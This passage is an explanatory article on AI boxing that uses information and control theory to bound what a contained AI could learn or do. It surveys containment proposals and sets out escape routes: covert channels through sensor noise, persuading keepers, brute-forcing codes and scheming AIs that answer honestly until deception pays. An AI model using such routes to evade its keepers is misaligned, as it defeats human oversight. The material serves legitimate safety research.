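# Containing a More Intelligent AI by Limiting Its Information

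## The idea of containing an AI by limiting its information

AI boxing means containing an artificial intelligence by restricting its contact with the outside world instead of shaping its aims. Writers on AI risk have discussed it since at least the early 2000s, usually imagining an AI more intelligent than its keepers. In 2023 Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon, of the research group Convergence Analysis, proposed an unusually strong version of the idea. They claimed that information theory, thermodynamics and control theory limit what any agent can do, however intelligent, and that keepers could use those limits to contain an AI. An AI with too little information about its surroundings cannot act on them effectively.

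Shovelain and Mckernon claimed that keepers can contain an AI of any intelligence if they can limit both what it knows when it starts and what reaches it while it runs. They granted that this is hard in practice and offered their article as an introduction to the idea. They also sketched a milder version, in which keepers withhold only the information that would help an AI to escape or do harm. That would leave the AI more useful, but they accepted that it would no longer guarantee containment.

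Limiting an AI's information is attractive because it promises a guarantee that would hold whatever the AI's aims turned out to be. The main alternative to boxing is alignment, the attempt to give an AI aims that its makers approve of, and nobody has a reliable way to check that it has worked. Observing the AI's behaviour is not enough, because an AI with bad aims and enough foresight would pass its tests. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper on how to test artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely, pointed out that some natural goal systems would give an AGI an incentive to tamper with its test environment or to talk its developers into doing something dangerous. Ordinary security, such as a lock or a guard, also fails against someone clever enough, and an AI more intelligent than its keepers is by assumption clever enough. A limit on information would avoid this weakness.

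### What a box can limit

Output boxing limits what an AI can send out or do. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, by Stuart Armstrong, gives the example of an oracle, an AI restricted to answering questions, that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Armstrong expected such a narrow output to slow down any attempt to manipulate the people who read it.

Input boxing limits what information an AI has or receives about the world. Shovelain and Mckernon imagined an AI whose only sensor is a single low-resolution camera, through which it gets its instructions. They noted that a capable AI could still learn something from what its keepers take for noise, because nearby voices make the camera vibrate, and magnetic fields and background radiation disturb the picture. Training data is also input. A language model trained on a large part of the web already holds a great deal of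 information about people and computers before anyone types a question, and disconnecting it from the internet afterwards doesn't remove that information.

Keepers can also limit an AI's internal operation, such as its speed or memory. Shovelain and Mckernon mentioned restarting an AI from the same initial state every second, which would stop it from carrying a plan from one second to the next. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, suggested a gentler form, wiping the AI's memory between tasks.

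Three engineering terms recur in this subject. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and other systems. *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) reports that more than 400 scientists asked for this kind of isolation in October 2026 for AI models capable of hacking. A sandbox is a restricted software environment in which a program runs apart from other systems. The computer running the sandbox may well have a network connection, so the sandbox is only as strong as the software that enforces it. A covert channel, such as the vibrating camera, is a path that carries information although nobody designed or permitted it to.

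### Measuring information

Defining "too little information" exactly requires a unit of information, and the mathematician Claude Shannon supplied one, the bit, in the 1940s. Gaining information about something means becoming less uncertain about it, as Pinkard and Waller (2022) explain in *A visual introduction to information theory*. Each halving of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, is worth one bit. The result of a fair coin toss therefore gives 1 bit, while the result of tossing a coin with heads on both sides gives none because it is already certain.

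A biased coin falls in between. Take one that lands heads 90% of the time. Heads is what everyone expected and gives only 0.15 bits, while the rarer tails gives 3.32 bits. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss. This average uncertainty is the entropy of the coin. In general, for a variable X whose outcomes x have probabilities p(x),

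H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)).

Entropy also limits how far anyone can compress a record. A long list of tosses of the biased coin fits into about 0.47 binary digits per toss, and no scheme that preserves the whole list can do better on average, however intelligent its designer.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Pinkard and Waller illustrate it with a black-and-white photograph of coloured objects, where the viewer sees an object's shape and wants to know its colour. Suppose there are four equally likely colours, so the viewer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If each shape comes in only two of the colours, equally often, seeing the shape halves the possibilities and the mutual information is 1 bit. If shape and colour are unrelated, it is zero. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable, and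 an input boxer relies on this limit. A sensor that reports only "on" or "off" cannot convey more than 1 bit about the world per reading, no matter who or what interprets it.

The last quantity is channel capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, works through a wire that carries 0s and 1s and flips each digit at random with a probability of 10%. The receiver gets one digit per use but cannot tell whether the wire flipped it, and that doubt amounts to the entropy of the 90/10 coin. Subtracting it leaves the capacity:

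C = 1 − H₂(0.1) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per use,

where H₂(f) is the entropy of a coin with probabilities f and 1 − f.

A sender who repeats every digit three times, and has the receiver take a majority vote, cuts the error rate from 10% to about 3% at a third of the speed. Reducing errors to one in a million billion this way takes about sixty repetitions. Shannon proved that near-perfect reliability does not require the speed to fall towards zero, as many engineers before him had believed. With well-designed codes and long enough messages, errors can be as rare as the sender likes at any rate below 0.53 bits per use, so two uses per digit are enough where plain repetition needed sixty. Above 0.53, no code makes communication reliable.

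This theorem has both good and bad implications for boxing. It sets the kind of limit Shovelain and Mckernon had in mind, since a superintelligence that uses this wire a thousand times can reliably send at most about 530 bits. Below that limit, though, intelligence helps a great deal, because a sender with good codes can send in two uses what a naive one sends in sixty. Adding noise also doesn't reduce the wire's capacity to zero unless the wire flips exactly half of its digits, which makes the output unrelated to the input.

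By the same arithmetic, each answer from Armstrong's three-answer oracle carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A thousand answers carry at most 1,585 bits, roughly enough to store 200 characters of plain text.

Bits measure how much information an AI receives, but not how important it is. Pinkard and Waller stress that the information content of an event depends on its probability, not on what the event represents. One bit can tell an AI whether it is raining or whether the night guard has gone home. If an AI's keepers know that it has received at most 100 bits, they know how much it could have learned, but they still have to work out separately what it could do with that information.

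### Proposals and doubts before 2023

The philosopher David Chalmers gave one of the best-known academic treatments of boxing. He asked how people might control the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI systems design better AI systems in quick succession. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), an audience member's account of a talk he gave that year, reports that he recommended creating AI inside simulated worlds, with "no red pills", no external input, and slow progress. (In the film *The Matrix*, the red pill takes people out of a simulation.) Shovelain and Mckernon later described input boxing as neglected, which was true of quantitative work on it, but Chalmers had already recommended it.

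In the paper that followed in 2010, Chalmers explained why input belonged on the list. An AI able to read human texts could build a good model of human psychology and use it to behave in whatever way would persuade its observers to let it out, without exchanging a word with them. Even without texts, the simulated world would contain traces of its designers. Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof box is unattainable and that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed. He still recommended virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems, because they would probably let people observe the AI before it had any power over the outside world, and because building AI in physical bodies seemed worse.

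Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, consider the narrower case of an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. In a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong warns that a box alone does not make a superintelligence safe, because an oracle can manipulate its keepers by offering each of them whatever they most want. He still argues for building the box, for two reasons. Physical confinement removes many escape routes that do not depend on people, which is useful even if persuasion remains possible. A safe oracle should also be much easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Opposed political and religious groups would want an autonomous AI to hold different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately.

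Armstrong doubted that restricting inputs would achieve much. He ranked it below resetting the oracle after each run and below running it inside nested virtual machines. He argued that a superintelligence can deduce a great deal from any question, and that its keepers cannot tell how much. Measuring exactly what an ideal reasoner could extract depends on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, which no program can compute in general. A superintelligence would approximate it better than people can, so its keepers might reveal a lot without noticing.

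Armstrong's doubt is a serious objection, but keepers can still limit how much information the AI receives. A question of 100 characters takes up 800 binary digits in ordinary computer storage, so it cannot carry more than 800 bits of information, no matter who reads it. However, the keepers cannot work out which facts the AI could infer by combining those bits with everything it already knows. The objection is therefore stronger against the milder version of input boxing, where keepers must judge what is dangerous to reveal, than against a simple cap on quantity. A cap that relies on quantity alone may have to be very low to be safe.

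Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the Singularity*, brought the subject closer to computer security by defining an "AI confinement problem", modelled on one that Butler Lampson had posed for ordinary programs in 1973. He also proposed a protocol for a more secure environment, which he said "might delay" harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) set out engineering guidelines for sandboxes meant to protect researchers against leaks, manipulation and cyberattacks by the program inside. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, was more pessimistic and collected arguments from several fields that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled.

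Turchin's paper is the most thorough inventory of containment measures from this period. It arranges more than fifty measures in four levels, modelled on nuclear power plants, which have several independent defences because any one of them may fail. The first level is fail-safe design of the AI. The second limits the AI's abilities and adds alarms that shut it down at a "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for the moment an AI starts working against its owners. The third isolates the AI from the outside world, and the fourth is meant to stop an AI that has already escaped. Turchin guessed, without data, that a box alone would have something like a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI, and wrote that anyone who actually needs the box has most likely failed already. He thought all the levels together could plausibly hold an AI of human ability but perhaps not a superintelligence.

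He therefore proposed using the AI as seldom as possible. If each answer carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, an oracle that answers only 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of never causing one. The calculation is correct for random accidents but fits a scheming AI badly, since such an AI could answer 999 questions honestly while waiting for the one where deception would benefit it.

Also in 2021, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, argued for its title's claim using computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot decide. Writing on the subject over the previous decade had been mostly pessimistic, and assumed that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way out of nearly any box. In 2023, Shovelain and Mckernon countered that some ways out are mathematically impossible.

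### Safety against usefulness

A box that lets no information out is safe, but it makes the AI inside useless. Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that an AI is of no interest to people unless it affects them somehow, and that merely observing it lets information out. In Shannon's terms, if the mutual information between an AI's work and what its operators see is zero, the operators learn nothing from that work. Any useful output needs a channel with some capacity, and the AI can use that capacity for purposes its operators didn't intend.

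Inputs raise the same problem. An AI has to know a good deal about human bodies to design a drug, and it has to know how software breaks to repair it. But a mathematical conjecture can be stated in a few lines, and an AI can look for a proof with no live connection and no knowledge of current events. Turchin's claim that an AI without internet access would be useless is therefore too strong. He added that such access can hardly be "read-only", because fetching a page means sending a request. How much usefulness an AI loses in a box depends heavily on the task. It loses the least when the problem is self-contained and people can check the answer without trusting the AI.

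Testing is another promising case. Shovelain and Mckernon suggested boxing models during safety evaluations, so that evaluators could provoke dangerous behaviour while containing its effects. The evaluators need little from the model beyond a record of what it did, which a person still has to read.

The value of the 2023 claim depends on the answers to three questions. Do theorems about channels and controllers apply to an AI that can reason and starts out knowing a great deal? Can anyone build the limits, given that both hardware and people leak information? If the limits hold, can the AI still do anything useful?

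## Theorems on how much control a given amount of information allows

In the theorems that bear on boxing, controlling a system means narrowing the range of states it can be in. A heating system controls a room if it keeps the temperature near 20 degrees in weather that would otherwise have left it anywhere between 5 and 30. Entropy measures how wide this range is, so the theorems measure control by the number of bits the controller removes from the entropy of the system's state. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, point out that being able to limit a system's entropy is necessary but not sufficient for controlling it.

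This definition does not depend on what anyone wants from the system, so a heater that holds a room at exactly 60 degrees controls it perfectly even if the people in it want it warmer. Observation alone does not count as control, because reading a thermometer reduces the observer's uncertainty about the room without changing the room.

Open-loop control means acting on a system without observing its state. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give the example of a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing. Closed-loop control, or feedback control, means using observations of the system's state to decide how to act on it. We can measure the value of this information by how much more a controller achieves with the observations than without them.

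### Requisite variety

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety in 1956. By "variety" he meant the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose sunshine warms a cold store by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees on a given day, and the only equipment for countering this is a cooler that removes exactly 2 degrees. The table gives the final temperature, in degrees above or below the target.

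| Warming by the sun | Cooler off | Cooler on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | +3 | +1 |

A good policy is to leave the cooler off when the sun adds 0 or 1 degrees and to run it otherwise. The store then ends up either on target or 1 degree too warm. No policy can produce the same temperature every day, because the four entries in each column are all different. One response can therefore bring at most one kind of day to a given temperature, and two responses can bring at most two, so four kinds of day lead to at least 4/2 = 2 final temperatures. To hit the target every day, the store would need a cooler with four settings.

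The law also has an entropy form. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, and let H(D|R) be the uncertainty about D that remains once R is known. Since no column repeats an entry, anyone who knows the response can work out the disturbance from the outcome and the outcome from the disturbance, so H(E|R) = H(D|R). Knowing R cannot increase uncertainty about E on average, which gives

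H(E) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D; R) ≥ H(D) − H(R),

where I(D; R) is the mutual information between disturbance and response. If the four kinds of day are equally likely, D has 2 bits of entropy. A cooler with two settings can supply at most 1 bit, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the temperature remains. The middle expression is stricter than a count of settings. A cooler with four settings but a broken light sensor has plenty of variety, yet its setting has no mutual information with the sunshine, and all 2 bits remain.

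The law depends on the assumption that no column repeats an entry. Insulation thick enough to cancel any amount of sun violates this assumption, because that single response gives the same outcome on all four days and requires no variety or information.

Some writers on AI safety have applied Ashby's law to an AI's keepers, treating the AI's behaviour as the disturbance and the keepers as the regulator. On this view, the keepers need as many distinct responses as the AI has distinct ways of going wrong. Someone who picks one of ten options once a minute supplies at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits a minute, and that rate does not rise as the AI becomes more capable. Even an honest AI could overwhelm its keepers by reporting every difficult decision to them.

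This argument works where every problem needs its own remedy, as when people supervise an AI that runs a complicated factory. It is much weaker where the keepers only want to prevent disaster and have a reliable off switch. Shutting the AI down works like the insulation, because one response ends many kinds of misbehaviour. The keepers then need only 1 bit per decision, to stop or continue. The decision must still be correct, and an AI that hides its misbehaviour makes this harder by reducing the mutual information between what it is doing and what they decide.

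### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ashby, proves something much weaker than its title. If the title were literally true, an agent could not control the world without a model of it, and withholding the information needed to build that model would prevent control.

Conant and Ashby considered a system in a random state, a regulator that sees the state and responds, and an outcome that depends on both. The cold store fits this description. They called a regulator good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible and is no more complicated than necessary.

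Their proof relies on the fact that moving probability from one outcome to another that is at least as likely always lowers the entropy. Suppose the manager of the cold store follows the policy above but tosses a coin on days when the sun adds 1 degree. The store is then on target half the time, 1 degree too warm three-eighths of the time and 1 degree too cold one-eighth of the time, so the entropy is 1.41 bits. If the manager instead always leaves the cooler off on those days, the entropy falls to 1 bit. In general, a regulator that lets the same state lead sometimes to one outcome and sometimes to another cannot be optimal. An optimal regulator could still choose at random between two responses with identical outcomes, but Conant and Ashby excluded that as unnecessary complexity. By their definition, a good regulator therefore always gives the same response to the same state.

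The theorem means no more than that by "model", so the rule "off for 0 or 1, on for 2 or 3" counts as a model of the sunshine. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematical paper. He noted that a regulator that just copies the system's state would qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. An ordinary room thermostat does not fit the set-up, because it measures the temperature it controls and not the weather that disturbs that temperature.

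Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first gave the regulator only partial data about the system and required it to maximise expected utility, the average value of the results weighted by their probability. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it had calculated the probability of each state of the system from the data and based its decision on those probabilities alone. But a regulator can act that way without calculating any probabilities, for example by using a table that lists the right response to every possible reading.

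To find a case where the regulator must contain a model, Wentworth added a delay. The regulator receives some data, stores part of it, and learns only later which task it faces. A courier is in this position if she studies a map in the morning, has to hand it back, and gets the delivery address at noon. What she remembers has to serve for any address she might be given. Wentworth's result needs four conditions:

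- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives at different times, and the regulator has to keep some of it until it decides.
- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without losing optimality.
- The range of possible tasks is wide enough. Whenever two sets of early data imply different probabilities for the system's states, at least one possible task calls for different decisions.

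The proof compares two sets of early data. If both imply the same probabilities for the system's states, the same decisions are best for every task, and storing the difference between the two sets would waste memory. If they imply different probabilities, the best decisions differ for at least one task, so the regulator has to store something different in each case. What it stores therefore corresponds one to one with the probabilities of the system's states given the data, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model.

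Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects to using the 1970 theorem, or a related principle in control engineering, as proof that agents need models. He argues that the definition of a model in these results is so permissive that it covers systems that use no internal model, so the results are not even evidence that agents need one. He says a real model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, in a form the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The objection is decisive against the original theorem but weaker against Wentworth's version, in which the stored probabilities are about the system and the regulator uses them to decide.

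In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) replace the goal of minimum entropy with that of staying within a set of acceptable states, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees. An agent is a good regulator if it and its environment have some collection of joint states, all acceptable, that they never leave once inside. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can then list the environment states that may accompany it within that collection, and treat the list as the agent's belief about its environment.

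Virgo and colleagues proved that these lists change as a careful person's beliefs would. After each action and sensor reading, the new list includes every environment state that the old list, the action and the reading still allow. It may also include states that have been ruled out, which corresponds to forgetting. The theorem covers every good regulator in a deterministic world that moves in discrete steps, and it doesn't require the agent to be simple or to see everything. Because the theorem is so general, the beliefs belong as much to the observer's description as to the agent. Even a doorstop counts as a good regulator, with a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this, but they call the doorstop's model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with every clue and reflect what the detective knows.

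An agent without a model in the ordinary sense can therefore still succeed. A doorstop works without one, and Virgo and colleagues note that research on artificial life has produced many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. A model becomes necessary under conditions like Wentworth's, and an AI that has to do well at many tasks it cannot foresee comes close to meeting them. But his proof applies to optimal agents with the smallest possible memory. An AI that is good enough but not optimal, or that has more memory than it needs, could work differently.

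### What a bit of observation is worth

Touchette and Lloyd measured a controller's information in bits, which avoids the question of what counts as a model. In their set-up, a system starts in a random state X, a controller takes an action C, and the system ends in a state X′. The starting state and the action determine the probability of each final state. The controller is open-loop if C has no mutual information with X, and closed-loop if it has some. The amount of control is the entropy removed, ΔH = H(X) − H(X′).

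One of two theorems proved in 2000 shows that acting at random never helps in open-loop control, where the controller cannot see the system. A controller that always takes the single best action does at least as well as one that mixes several, because mixing adds uncertainty about which action the system received.

Their main theorem limits closed-loop control:

ΔH ≤ B + I(X; C),

where B is the largest entropy reduction that open-loop control can achieve. Observing the system can thus raise the ceiling on control by at most one bit for each bit observed. Touchette and Lloyd originally proved this by treating the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant. Their 2004 paper gives a more direct proof:

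1. Consider only the cases in which the controller's observations lead it to take one particular action, c. In those cases the system's state has some distribution of its own, usually narrower than the original one. All of them receive the same action, so within this group the controller is in effect acting blind.
2. Acting blind removes at most B bits. Hence H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − B.
3. Averaging over all the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B. The overall entropy H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C), since knowing the action cannot increase uncertainty on average.
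4. Therefore H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + B. The difference H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information I(X; C), which completes the proof.

The proof does not restrict how the controller chooses its action based on its observations, so the limit holds however intelligent the controller is.

The second step works only if B covers the narrower distributions as well as the original one, so the 2004 paper defines B as the maximum over all actions and all possible starting distributions. It states that using the actual starting distribution alone would not be enough. *Proof Explained*, a step-by-step guide to the theorem, shows why with a system whose state is a string of five binary digits and whose action is a guess. A correct guess resets the string to 00000, and a wrong guess replaces it with a random string other than 00000.

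Suppose this string is equally likely to be 00001 or 00010, so its entropy is 1 bit. A controller that can tell which it is always guesses correctly and removes the whole bit. A blind controller guesses correctly half the time and otherwise scrambles the string, which leaves about 3.48 bits of entropy, 2.48 more than at the start. If B were the largest entropy reduction a blind controller could achieve from this starting distribution, it would be −2.48 bits, and the inequality would limit the informed controller to −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, which is wrong because that controller removed 1 bit. Over all starting distributions, the largest blind reduction is 0, which a blind controller can achieve if the string is certain from the outset. With B = 0, the limit is 1 bit, exactly what the informed controller removed.

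#### The controlled-NOT example

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a controlled-NOT gate, which flips one bit whenever another bit is 1. The system is a single bit, which the controller can either flip or leave alone. Without a sensor, neither action reduces uncertainty about the bit, so B is 0. If the controller has a perfect sensor and flips the bit whenever it reads 1, the bit always ends up as 0. The controller has then removed all of the bit's initial entropy, using exactly that amount of information.

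Suppose the controller flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the bit ends up as 1 in exactly those cases, leaving 0.47 bits of entropy. For a bit that started as a fair coin toss, the reduction is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The sensor also supplies 0.53 bits, the capacity of a wire that flips 10% of its digits, so the controller reaches the limit. If the bit starts as 1 only 20% of the time, the controller falls short of the limit, because the sensor supplies about 0.36 bits but the flipping removes only 0.25.

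Using information better therefore improves control, but only up to the limit. In another example in the 2004 paper, a controller shifts an object towards a target after reading its position from a noisy sensor. If the noise is as large as the spread of possible positions, each reading carries half a bit of information about the position. Correcting by the full reading removes no entropy, because it replaces the error in position with the error of the sensor. Correcting by half the reading removes half a bit of entropy, which is the most that any rule, however intelligent, can remove with the same sensor.

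The common summary of the theorem, that one bit of information gives at most one bit of control, holds for the total above B, but a single extra bit can add more than one bit of control. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025), an introduction to the theorem, describes a guessing game with a random five-digit binary string. A correct guess turns the string into 00000, and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. The string starts with 5 bits of entropy. The best blind guess lowers this to 4.94, and *Proof Explained* calculates that a player who sees the first four digits can lower it to 2.83. A player who sees all five can lower it to 0, so the fifth digit alone adds 2.83 bits of control. Information can also add no control, as when a player sees all five digits but enters the opposite of each and so never guesses correctly.

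#### Actions that need no information

Touchette and Lloyd remark that the controlled-NOT controller needs information only because its actions are not dissipative. A dissipative action sends many different states to fewer, and the controller doesn't have to observe anything to use it. For example, resetting a computer to its factory settings puts it in a known condition whatever was on it before, so the person who presses the button need not know anything about its contents. By Landauer's principle, which links erasing information to the release of heat, the entropy moves into the surroundings.

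*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* makes the same point with ways to block out noise. Earplugs reduce the sound that reaches the ear without having any information about it. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave, so their internal state shares much information with the sound. They can do things that earplugs cannot, such as letting voices through.

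This greatly limits what can be concluded from the theorem. If any available action sends every state to the same state, B is as large as the system's entropy can be, and the inequality allows complete control with no information. Brakes, latches, walls and reset buttons work like this to some degree. To use the theorem to bound how much an agent can control, one has to know what the agent can do as well as what it can observe.

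### Holding a system steady

The inequality above covers one observation followed by one action. Many systems drift away from where a controller wants them, so the controller has to keep observing and correcting. Touchette and Lloyd considered a chaotic system, in which every available action pushes neighbouring states further apart. If the mildest action spreads them by a factor of 2^λ at each step, even the best open-loop control adds λ bits of entropy per step. A controller therefore needs at least λ bits of observation per step to stop the entropy from growing.

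The data-rate theorem gives a similar threshold for linear systems, in which a deviation grows or shrinks in proportion to its size. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter published a well-known version in 2004. Take a system whose deviation from its target doubles at every step. A controller that knows the deviation to within 1 centimetre will know it only to within 2 centimetres one step later, and it takes 1 bit to halve that range again. If the controller receives less than 1 bit per step, its uncertainty grows without limit, however it processes what it receives. For a system with several independent directions of motion, where deviations multiply by a₁, a₂ and so on at each step, the requirement is

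information rate > Σ log₂|aᵢ| bits per step,

counting only the directions in which deviations grow.

The threshold can be very low, even for a task that looks difficult. When a weight balanced on top of a light one-metre rod begins to topple, its deviation grows by a factor of about 23 each second. Keeping it upright therefore takes a little over 4.5 bits per second, though real controllers need more because of noise and delay. By comparison, a camera that sent one black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels each second could convey up to 100 bits per second.

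Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, identify several gaps in the data-rate theorem. It gives the information needed to keep a system from running away, but not the amount needed to hold it precisely. For a system that is already stable it gives no useful limit. It also applies to linear, deterministic systems, while most real systems are neither. Their own result, posted in July 2026 and revised in November, fills these gaps with a single inequality:

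information rate ≥ passive entropy rate.

The passive entropy rate is how fast the system's entropy would begin to rise if control stopped. For example, suppose a controller holds a small particle in water near one spot. Random collisions constantly push the particle away, and the controller has to undo their effect as fast as it accumulates. The more tightly the controller holds the particle, the faster the particle's entropy would rise on release.

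The derivation divides time into very short steps. In a steady state the entropy stays constant, so in each step the controller must remove exactly as much entropy as the system's own behaviour adds. The controller acts by shifting the state, and a shift of known size leaves entropy unchanged. It can therefore reduce entropy only by making the shift depend on the state, which means the shift must carry information about the state. Leighton and colleagues count the information that passes from the system's history to each control action, excluding what earlier actions already reveal.

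The theorems assume that, without control, the system's next change depends only on its present state and not on how it got there, but the controller may remember everything. The inequality always limits how much the shift depends on the system's state, but it limits the information reaching the controller only if the controller's own state determines the shift. For example, a spring that pulls harder the further an object moves from its resting point makes the shift depend on the object's state, though whoever installed the spring learns nothing about that state.

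#### The cost of keeping a bit correct

The simplest example is a bit that flips at random at an average rate of γ per unit of time, with a controller that tries to keep it at 0. Let ρ be the fraction of time it is correct. If control stops, the random flips reduce the probability that the bit is correct at a rate of γ(2ρ − 1). Each small loss of probability raises the entropy by log₂(ρ/(1 − ρ)) times its size. Multiplying the two gives the minimum information rate in bits:

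γ(2ρ − 1) · log₂(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

For a flip rate of 1, the formula gives these values:

| Fraction of time correct | Minimum bits per unit of time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 2.54 |
| 99% | 6.50 |
| 99.9% | 9.94 |

Without control, a bit is correct half the time, so 50% accuracy requires no information. Improving from 99% to 99.9% cuts the errors to a tenth and requires about 3.4 more bits per unit of time. Perfect control would require an infinite rate of information. Tightening a limit on information therefore reduces an agent's precision gradually, and an agent that can tolerate frequent errors needs very little information.

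Leighton and colleagues also found the controller that reaches this minimum. At the 70% level, it flips wrong bits back at a rate of 2.33 and flips correct bits to the wrong value at a rate of 0.43. A controller that never flipped correct bits would need more information, because it would have to distinguish right from wrong more sharply than a 70% target requires. More generally, the best controller reproduces the system's random behaviour run backwards in time. This reaches the minimum exactly when the system's own random changes have the same probabilities in every state, and Leighton and colleagues conjecture that it comes close for most other systems.

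Bacteria control their movement with very little information. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that living bacteria steering by chemical signals have an information rate on the order of 0.01 bits per second. They proved that, in a model where a microbe can sense only part of what it would need to steer perfectly, the best strategy when information is very scarce is to reverse direction at well-chosen moments. Some real bacteria move this way. They don't need a detailed picture of their surroundings, because a slight bias in the right direction, repeated for long enough, gets them where they need to go.

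The passive entropy rate can also be negative, when the controller's goal is to spread a system over a wider range of states than it would occupy on its own. In one such case, Leighton and colleagues find that the best control requires no information. Scattering things takes less information than arranging them, so this limit does little to constrain an agent that aims to create disorder.

#### Controllers that learn

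Older results in control theory often assumed a controller of a particular mathematical form, usually linear with fixed settings. A controller that learns from experience need not have that form. In *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Fang and Zhu (2020) derived limits on the size of the remaining error that hold for any causal controller (one that cannot observe the future) that keeps the system stable, including those based on machine learning. Their result does not limit the rate of information.

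In their set-up a random disturbance acts on a linear system, and the controller tries to cancel it. The error is whatever remains of the disturbance after the correction. Their limit on its largest value is

largest error ≥ ½ · M · 2^h.

M is the product of the factors by which the system multiplies deviations at each step, counting only factors above 1. h measures how uncertain the next disturbance is to someone who knows all the earlier ones. If each disturbance is an independent random number between −1 and 1, h is 1 bit. In a stable system, M is 1, so the largest error must be at least 1, which is as large as the largest disturbance. In a system that doubles its deviations at each step, the largest error must be at least 2.

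The limit depends on how predictable the disturbance actually is, even if it looks random. If a computer program generates the disturbance as a sequence of random-looking numbers, a controller that works out the program from earlier numbers can predict all the later ones. The uncertainty h then has no lower limit, and the minimum error falls to zero. A more intelligent controller has no advantage against true randomness, but it may find a pattern that the people containing it mistook for noise.

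## The argument for limiting inputs, and the lock that defeats its simplest form

Shovelain and Mckernon treated an AI's information about the outside world as a budget. The AI starts with a stock of information, C, from its training data and anything else its makers built in. Its sensors add to this stock, and they supposed that acting on the world uses some of it up. At time T the AI therefore holds

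I_T = C + information received − information used.

They also supposed that anything the AI might want to do requires some minimum amount of information about its surroundings. If I_X is the minimum for the easiest escape, the AI is boxed as long as I_T < I_X. Suppose it starts with 200 bits, receives 10 bits a day and uses up none, and the easiest escape requires 1,000 bits. It then stays boxed for 80 days, and greater intelligence would not let it escape sooner.

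The argument works only if all of the following are true:

- The AI has no more information than a logically omniscient reasoner, one that draws every conclusion its information allows, would have in its place.
- Its information about the world comes only from its initial stock and its sensors.
- Its keepers can measure and limit both.
- Acting on the world uses information up.
- Every escape requires some information, and the minimum depends on the AI's surroundings and not on the AI.
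- The keepers know this minimum, or at least a figure safely below it.
- The AI cannot use the little it knows to obtain more.

To be on the safe side, Shovelain and Mckernon assumed that the AI is logically omniscient. No real AI can draw every conclusion from its data, so limits that contain a logically omniscient AI would also contain a real one. Even perfect reasoning gives no information about facts that the data leave open, such as the result of a coin toss the AI never saw.

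But the assumption also makes escape easier. Much of the encryption on the internet uses a public key that determines a private key. The private key stays secret only because outsiders would take too long to calculate it. A logically omniscient AI that sees the public key also knows the private one, without needing more information. Under this assumption, keepers can rely only on randomly generated secrets.

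The minimum information an AI needs to escape also depends on what it can do. A door with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible codes, so a prisoner who gets one attempt needs log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, to be sure of opening it. With unlimited attempts, the prisoner can try every code and needs no information about the right one. Limiting inputs therefore protects this door only if the number of attempts is also limited, which is a form of output boxing.

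### Wentworth's conjecture

John Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, conjectured that observing N more bits allows an agent to perform at most N more bits of optimization, meaning steering the world towards a goal. This rule would have supported the budget argument. To make it exact, he gave the agent a random goal, written as a long string of binary digits. The amount of optimization is the number of bits someone could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. Touchette and Lloyd's measure instead counts any reduction in entropy as control, even if the agent had no choice about the result.

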